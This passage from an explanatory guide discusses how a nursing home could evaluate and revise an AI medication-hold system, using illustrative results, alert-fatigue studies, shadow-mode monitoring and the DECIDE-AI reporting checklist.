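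Managers and nurses may describe the same stop differently because they face different legal risks. According to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog summarising a May report by the American Nurses Association, nursing leaders commonly feared that AI-influenced decisions could put nurses' licences at risk. A nurse might therefore play down ignoring an alert, while a manager might avoid saying that she knew about a fault and left the system on. Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider legal protection for organisations that share information about AI safety problems. Without such protection, researchers should be cautious about an answer such as "we have never needed to stop it". They can ask about the last time someone considered stopping the system, and explain in advance whether a court could obtain the interview notes.

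The supplier's contract can also affect what managers do and say. It may require the care company to pay while the AI is off, prevent staff from discussing faults, or leave the stop control with the supplier. Researchers should read these terms before interviewing managers, and check whether the supplier must announce new versions that could affect safety, as Joyce and colleagues recommend. CommonSpirit dropped the supplier of an AI note-taking tool during a contract renegotiation because the supplier would not meet the health system's requirements on patient data. A care company halfway through a five-year contract may find it harder to drop its supplier.

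Managers may fear blame most when they stop a system that turns out to have been working. Suppose a type of warning signals a real fault three times in ten, but stopping the AI is still the right response because a missed fault could kill someone. A manager who always stops it will seem to have overreacted seven times in ten. Everyone will see the late doses and extra work, but nobody will be able to identify a resident she saved.

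Senior leaders can add to this pressure even when they mean well. According to the American Hospital Association, CommonSpirit's AI dashboard also displays the number 120, which is how many people died in North American hospital car parks and garages in a year. It is there to remind staff that there are risks everywhere in healthcare and that AI is not uniquely dangerous. That is a fair point, but a manager could also take it as a hint not to raise concerns.

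An experiment can measure fear of blame more directly than an interview. Researchers would give senior managers from several companies the same account of a home manager who stopped the AI after a worrying report. A random half would read that engineers later found a fault, and the other half that they found none. Both groups would then rate her decision. Since she knew the same things in both versions, a lower rating in the second would show that senior managers judge a shutdown by its outcome, which gives home managers good reason to hesitate before stopping the AI.

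## Combining conflicting results and deciding what to change

The nursing home's interviews, questionnaires, logs and case reviews give conflicting results about whether its medication holds are working. The researchers need to find out why before they change anything.

### One table for all the findings

A joint display is a table that puts the results of different methods side by side, with one row for each topic. *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods*, a guide for nursing researchers, describes checking these results for confirmation (the results agree), expansion (they show different aspects of the same thing) and discordance (they contradict each other).

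The invented results below come from the month in which the AI held 300 doses, 75 of them justifiably. The early-dose rule, which held the Saturday painkiller, stops a dose if the chart shows the resident had the last one too recently. The patch rule stops a new opioid skin patch until the nurse confirms she has removed the old one.

| Topic | Interviews | Questionnaires | Logs | Case reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
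| **Early-dose rule** | Nurse: "I'm glad it's there" | 10 of 12 nurses approve of it | 155 holds, of which nurses overrode 142 | 5 holds justified, 150 unjustified |
| **Patch rule** | Nurse: "It treats me like a student" | 9 of 12 nurses find it burdensome | 20 holds, of which nurses overrode 12 | 8 old patches still on; nurses removed all 8 |
| **Notices to families** | Manager: "No complaints." Daughter: "Did he get it or not?" | The manager rates the system 4.5 out of 5; 20 of 50 relatives can tell whether the dose was given | 300 notices, 1 request for review | 6 correct doses over 30 minutes late, 4 of them never explained |

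### Reading the conflicts

The home's nurses approve of the early-dose rule but override 92% of its holds. The same conflict is common with prescribing software. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, staff generally favour warnings about drug interactions, yet override up to 90% of them. The case reviews found that 97% of the rule's holds were unjustified, so the nurses were mostly right to override them.

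The patch rule is disliked but protective, so the home should keep the check and make it less work. When the hold appears at the cart, the nurse has to walk back to the bedroom and help the resident undress again. A reminder before she enters the room would save the second trip. The eight patches don't prove that the rule prevented eight overdoses, though, because some nurses might have noticed the old patch anyway.

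The manager and the families disagree because they judge the system by different things. She counts complaints, but families who do not understand a notice may not know they have anything to complain about. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, found a similar gap at a Boston hospital. A member of the information systems team considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time, while clinicians wanted alerts relevant to the patient in front of them. Only four clinicians answered an email sent to about 444, and colleagues suggested the other 11, so these 15 may have held stronger views than most clinicians.

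People who run alert systems may also have little evidence for their opinions. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, 17 respondents judged how effective their hospitals' alerts were. Eight were negative, seven neutral and two positive, and none offered evidence. The home should therefore not average the manager's 4.5 with the families' answers. It can fix the notices without changing the holds, for example by adding "given at 8:17 pm".

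Some results conflict because of a study's timing or measures. *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a study that offered 126 people over 60 advice on claiming welfare benefits. Health questionnaires showed almost no effect, but the 25 people interviewed described wide-ranging improvements. The researchers checked the quality of each dataset, compared the interviewees with the other participants, collected more data, and asked whether the advice had worked as planned and whether both methods measured the same outcomes. They found that 14% of those eligible for money had not received it by the first follow-up, and the rest had been receiving it for only two months on average. The questionnaires also missed much of what people valued, such as being able to pay for help at home.

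The nursing home can make the same checks. If the nurses answered the questionnaire in March and the logs cover June, or if no night nurse agreed to an interview, the results may conflict for reasons unrelated to the holds. Researchers should make these checks on welcome results too, so that they don't explain away only the unwelcome ones.

### Removing, tightening or softening a rule

*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for a US government agency, found moderate-strength evidence that improved or targeted medication alerts reduce errors and harm. The review excluded nursing homes. It also found that benefits and harms were generally studied separately, which makes the net benefit hard to estimate.

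The simplest change is to remove a rule. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) reports that volunteer doctors, nurses and pharmacists reviewed 84 alerts, a fifth of the hospital's rule-based total. They switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. Staff then received 71,227 fewer interruptive alerts a week, a fall of 15%. The announcement doesn't count the errors that the old alerts would have caught, so it doesn't show whether care stayed as safe.

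Dislike alone is a poor reason to remove an alert. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports on a hospital that surveyed its physicians about 35 types of alert and then removed two that could be omitted with little risk. The hospital kept the most disliked alert, which warned that pharmacists would no longer check prescriptions that day.

Raising a threshold keeps the rule but makes it respond to fewer cases. The safest way to choose the new level is to run it silently first. At the Boston hospital, new alerts usually run in silent mode for a few weeks, sometimes up to a month, before anyone sees them. The home's supplier could replay past doses at several thresholds and have a pharmacist check which justified holds would disappear.

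Improving the model may achieve more than raising the alert threshold. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that a commercial machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules, and that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. If "eight times" means per alert, the new system led to only about a twelfth as many changes in total. A hospital would need to know what happened to patients in the cases where the old rules would have prompted a change and the new system didn't before it counted the drop in alerts as an improvement.

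Turning a hard stop into a soft one reduces the risk of delay, the problem that ended the warfarin trial early, but softening an alert too far can make it useless. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) randomised 596 visits to neurology clinics in which a statistical model predicted a raised risk of a suicide attempt. Clinicians saw either a pop-up they could dismiss or an icon in the patient's record. They decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the icon, which shows that an icon is a very weak safeguard if clinicians have no reason to look at it. Neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in the next 30 days, so the trial cannot show whether the extra assessments protected anyone.

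### Changing who gets the hold, and when

Some of the most encouraging evidence is for sending alerts to someone other than the prescriber. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts, excluding hard stops. On average, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice from pop-ups that interrupted them and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways. Sorting alerts by risk, offering shortcuts and requiring a reason for an override did not appear to help. Only matching alerts to people's roles appeared to help, mainly by sending them to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber.

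The comparison uses 15 studies of pop-ups and seven of alternatives, only four of which involved pharmacists. Those four covered topics such as antibiotics and doses for patients with weak kidneys, where prescribers may be more willing to take advice. Pharmacists also filter out irrelevant alerts before phoning anyone. In the warfarin trial, however, pharmacists' interventions were much less effective than the block.

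Acceptance rates also depend on how researchers count. Some count clicks inside the pop-up, while others search the patient's chart for later changes. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that did both, and chart review gave higher rates in each (41% versus 26%, 66% versus 40%, and 47% versus 18%). Chart review can overstate an alert's effect, since the prescriber might have made the change anyway. The home should use the same method before and after its redesign, or it could mistake a new way of counting for an improvement.

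A second-hand report seems to contradict the finding on sorting by risk. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites a comparison in which clinicians accepted all of the most severe warnings where the software ranked alerts by severity, and 34% where it did not. The 100% rate suggests that clinicians could not override those warnings, in which case the figure shows the effect of a hard stop and is weak evidence about ranking.

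People often can't act when an alert appears. *Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise to Prevent Falls* describes an alert that appeared when a clinician opened the visit, sometimes before the patient had arrived, and required an immediate decision. Clinicians often cancelled or deferred it. Some people Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted to deal with non-urgent alerts in a batch, or in the afternoon while writing notes. A "later" button alone is not enough. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, postponing an alert took staff as long as completing it, partly because it kept coming back.

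Testing new wording takes little effort. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* reports four rounds of testing with 12 participants in total. After the first round, the designers added explanations, which made the alert too wordy, so they shortened it. The average task time fell from 86 to 65 seconds, but with only about three people in each round, differences between participants could explain part of the drop.

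Most of these options still take someone's time. If a pharmacist spent ten minutes screening each of the home's 120 monthly evening holds, that would take 20 hours a month and save nurses only four, at two minutes a hold. The home could justify that for opioids but not for vitamins. If one nurse has to cover two corridors, adding another nurse may help more than changing the software. None of these alert studies tested that, so the home would have to try it.

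### The nursing home's decision

The early-dose rule is the obvious candidate for removal. Without it, the AI would hold 145 doses a month instead of 300, and 70 of those 145 holds (48%) would be justified, up from 25%. At two minutes a hold, handling time would fall from ten hours a month to just under five.

The two-minute average needs checking because the median response in the home's log was six seconds. The average must come from a minority of slow cases and the time nurses spend finding their place again. If nurses dismiss most early-dose holds in six seconds and carry on, removing all 155 would save closer to 15 minutes a month than five hours.

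Removing the rule would lose five correct catches. Nurses heeded three of the five, so about three more doses a month would reach residents too early. But nurses also obeyed ten of the rule's unjustified holds, and those residents would now get the right dose. Removing the rule is worthwhile unless an early dose does, on average, more than about three times as much harm as a correct dose withheld or changed.

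Whether the rule is worth keeping depends on the drug. If four of the five early doses were laxatives or vitamins and the fifth was an opioid, which could stop a frail resident breathing, the home could keep the rule for opioids alone. Opioids accounted for 15 of the rule's 155 holds.

| | Keep the rule | Remove it | Keep it for opioids only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holds a month** | 300 | 145 | 160 |
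| **Justified holds** | 75 (25%) | 70 (48%) | 71 (44%) |
| **Handling time** | 10 hours | 4 hours 50 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| **Lost catches** | None | 5, including an opioid | 4, none an opioid |

This is the better choice because the home keeps the most important catch by spending an extra half hour a month, even though full removal gives a slightly higher share of justified holds. However, five catches in one month is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from two to 12 a month, so the pharmacist should look at earlier months before the home decides.

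No single group should make this decision. Nurses save the time, but it is residents who take the extra doses. The manager may be blamed for a missed error but seldom has to deal with a hold. Khan and Schnipper heard from committee members that their colleagues tended to favour too many alerts, partly because they did not trust clinicians to do the right thing. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, volunteers proposed changes, and the programme's sponsors or clinical committees decided whether to accept them. The home could have the pharmacist and a doctor grade the severity of each error that would no longer be caught, then put the options to a group that includes day and night nurses, the manager, a resident and a relative. The group should agree how much risk is acceptable for each class of drug before seeing how much time each option saves.

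The rule fails mainly because nurses enter doses late, so the home should also try a handheld device for recording them at the bedside. It should wait three months before doing so, or it won't know which change had which effect.

### What to check afterwards

The removed part of the rule should keep running in shadow mode, so that the log still shows which doses it would have held. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* used a similar design in reverse, running an alert silently before showing it to clinicians. The share of patients with sinusitis who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. The researchers also tracked supportive care, which the alert was not meant to affect, and it hardly changed (66% and 71%), so it is less likely that prescribing improved for some unrelated reason. The home could use the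 patch rule as a similar comparison. If nurses suddenly start overriding that rule more often too, the cause may be new agency staff.

Reviewing all 140 shadow holds a month would take the pharmacist 23 hours. Reviewing a random 30 a month would take five hours, roughly the time the nurses save, which is reasonable for three months but not indefinitely. If the rule's record stays the same, about two or three of the 90 reviewed holds should be justified. Seven or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so seven is a sensible threshold for restoring the rule. If the true rate had tripled, the sample would still fall short of seven about one time in three, so the home should also restore the rule immediately if a resident comes to serious harm from a dose the rule would have held.

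Fewer false alarms may make nurses take the remaining holds more seriously. Nurses would need to heed 63% of justified holds instead of 61% to make up for the two catches lost under the opioid-only option. The home could not detect such a small improvement in three months, so it should not rely on one. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends monitoring response times, reasons for overrides, later safety and how alerts are distributed across roles. The home should also repeat the questionnaires, including the families', and check whether correct doses now arrive on time.

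After three months, someone has to be responsible for the next review. An information systems worker told Khan and Schnipper that the hospital had "slacked a bit" in checking alerts after launch. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviews every alert at least once every two years. The nursing home should review its alerts sooner than that if the supplier updates the AI. It should also do so if the handheld device works, because accurate recording times could make the early-dose rule worth having again.

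### Reporting the study

Other homes can learn from this decision only if they can see how the home reached it. DECIDE-AI is a checklist of what to report in early, small-scale studies of AI decision support with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Several of the items cover human factors or closely related information.

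| What DECIDE-AI asks for | What the nursing home would report |
|---|---|
| The human factors methods, the situations studied and the users involved | The observations, tests and interviews, and how many night and agency nurses took part |
| Usability results and users' learning curves | SUS scores, failed tasks, and how responses changed over the first months |
| How often users agreed with the AI, and why they departed from it | Responses to justified and unjustified holds, with the nurses' reasons |
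| Changes to the workflow | Phone calls to the manager and extra trips to bedrooms |
| Changes to the system, with dates, reasons and effects | The end of the early-dose rule for most drugs, and what followed |
| Errors, their causes, and any harm, including indirect harm | Wrong doses that got through and correct doses that came late |

The checklist counts users as study participants alongside patients, so a report has to describe the nurses as well as the residents. It also allows that a system may change during an early study, if the researchers report the change. A large trial would normally need a fixed version. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, two related guidelines cover that later stage, with SPIRIT-AI applying to the trial's protocol and CONSORT-AI to its results, including the skills users need and an analysis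 of errors.

DECIDE-AI leaves out trust because the experts knew of no commonly accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. It also has no item on pausing or shutting down a system, and its definition of a user mentions professionals and patients but not relatives. Researchers could therefore complete the checklist without asking whether a daughter understood a notice or whether anyone could stop the AI at night. Vasey and colleagues describe the items as a minimum and warn that following them does not make a study good, so the home should add questions about relatives' understanding and about stopping the AI.
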